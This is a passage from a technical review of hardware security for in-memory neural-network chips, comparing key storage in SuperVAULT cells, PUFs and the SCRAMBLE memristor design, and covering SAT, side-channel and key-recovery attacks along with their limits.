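In simulation, cells with an energy barrier of nine times the thermal energy lost the key within nanoseconds, leaving about half the bits wrong. Cooling made little difference to these cells, even at 0.1 K per nanosecond, about 100 times the fastest rate the team cites. It did slow the decay in cells with barriers of 14 or 15 times the thermal energy. Real cells might last longer than the simulated ones, since the standard formula for magnetic lifetimes gives about eight microseconds for the lowest barrier. That would still be far too little time to freeze the chip.

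Rangarajan and colleagues also ran SAT attacks on three digital test circuits with 64, 128 and 256 key gates. More than 1,000 runs on each circuit failed, because the decaying key made the circuit's answers inconsistent. But the decay begins only after the chip detects an attack, for example through unauthorised use of its test port. A thief who queries a CIM chip through its normal inputs looks like any other user, so the key does not decay and the chip keeps giving correct answers.

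The key also disappears when the power goes off, so the chip needs a PUF or a secure connection to restore the key. SuperVAULT therefore protects a key in use but doesn't replace the other methods.

| Where the key is | What remains without power | What the chip needs at each start | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM (Huang and colleagues) | Nothing | The key | Simulation |
| Memristor PUF (Nili and colleagues) | Variation between cells | A challenge and helper data | Measured arrays |
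| Ferroelectric PUF (Shao and colleagues) | Random bits in cells | Challenges from the server | Simulation |
| Superparamagnetic cells (Rangarajan and colleagues) | Nothing | The key | Simulation |

### Hiding the design from the foundry

A foundry doesn't have the key, but it has the circuit layout, so it might copy the design. Reconfigurable hardware gives the foundry less to copy, because the owner programs the important parts after manufacture.

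SCRAMBLE, by Rangarajan and colleagues, puts a programmable memristor layer above a layer of generic digital logic. The upper layer stores the weights and selects the activation function, the nonlinear function applied to each neuron's sum. The logic below can compute ReLU, sigmoid or tanh. If a foundry made extra chips, the hardware would work but would lack the weights and activation settings that define the network.

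This adds only a little to ordinary practice, since owners normally load weights after manufacture. There are only three activation functions to choose from, so a thief could try each one. The team's 16 × 16 design used 10.1 mW, compared with 15.6 mW for Neurocube, an older digital design, and took up about a sixth of Neurocube's area. But it took 52 nanoseconds, compared with Neurocube's 3.3, because memristors are slower to read.

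To test security, the team set up a reference network for each of three array sizes (16 × 16, 32 × 32 and 64 × 64) and made 1,000 random guesses at each network's weights and activation function. The guessed networks' outputs differed from the correct outputs in roughly 30–60% of their bits.

This test measures only resistance to blind guessing. Anyone training a substitute would compare its outputs with the right answers and adjust the weights, but the simulated attacker never does this. The share of wrong bits is also an unreliable measure of a network's performance. The numbers 127 (01111111) and 128 (10000000) are nearly equal but differ in all eight bits, while a single wrong bit in the top position can change a small output into a large one.

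SCRAMBLE's layers also suit split manufacturing, in which one factory makes the transistors and lower wiring and another adds the upper layers. The first factory sees circuits with many connections missing. In ordinary chips, it can often guess the missing connections because designers tend to place connected parts close together. Rangarajan and colleagues argue that such guesses would reveal little about SCRAMBLE, because the missing wires lead only to a regular grid of memristors. The owner still has to trust the second factory, or at least prevent the two factories from comparing layouts.

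Neither measure protects a finished chip from a user with laboratory equipment, because the sold product contains both layers and the programmed memristors. SCRAMBLE's security analysis assumes that the user cannot probe the cells. Rangarajan and colleagues suggest that memristors that can switch between non-volatile and volatile modes could be an improvement, because the weights would fade.

### When the thief is the user

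Even a perfectly hidden key has to reach the circuits that use it. *Research on Memristors in Hardware Security* (2026) points out that on-chip storage doesn't by itself prevent power, electromagnetic, timing or fault attacks. Error correction may also leak information, because it processes the PUF's response every time the chip rebuilds the key. TUM's *Physical Unclonable Functions* lists a 2017 paper by Tebelmann, Pehl and Sigl on electromagnetic analysis of this step. Masking, as in MIT's secure macro, can limit such leaks.

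A strong PUF doesn't make up for a weak encoding either. In their work on binary networks, Rajendran and colleagues assume that PUF responses always stay hidden, and suggest stretching responses that are too short with a key derivation function. But *Attack on a PUF-based Secure* (2025) describes how to recover the key without reading the PUF in a similar scheme that swaps columns of a binary network. The wrong key reduces that network's accuracy on handwritten digits from 96.04% to 52.96%, so a partly correct key can improve accuracy noticeably. The attacker finds the key from these changes in accuracy, so the method works with any type of memory.

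A PUF also ties the key to a chip rather than a person. If the chip can regenerate its key without help, it unlocks the network for whoever holds it, including someone who bought it to steal the network. A server that has to approve each start can shut out a device after its owner reports it stolen, but it would normally still approve a paying customer who is recording the network's answers to train a copy.
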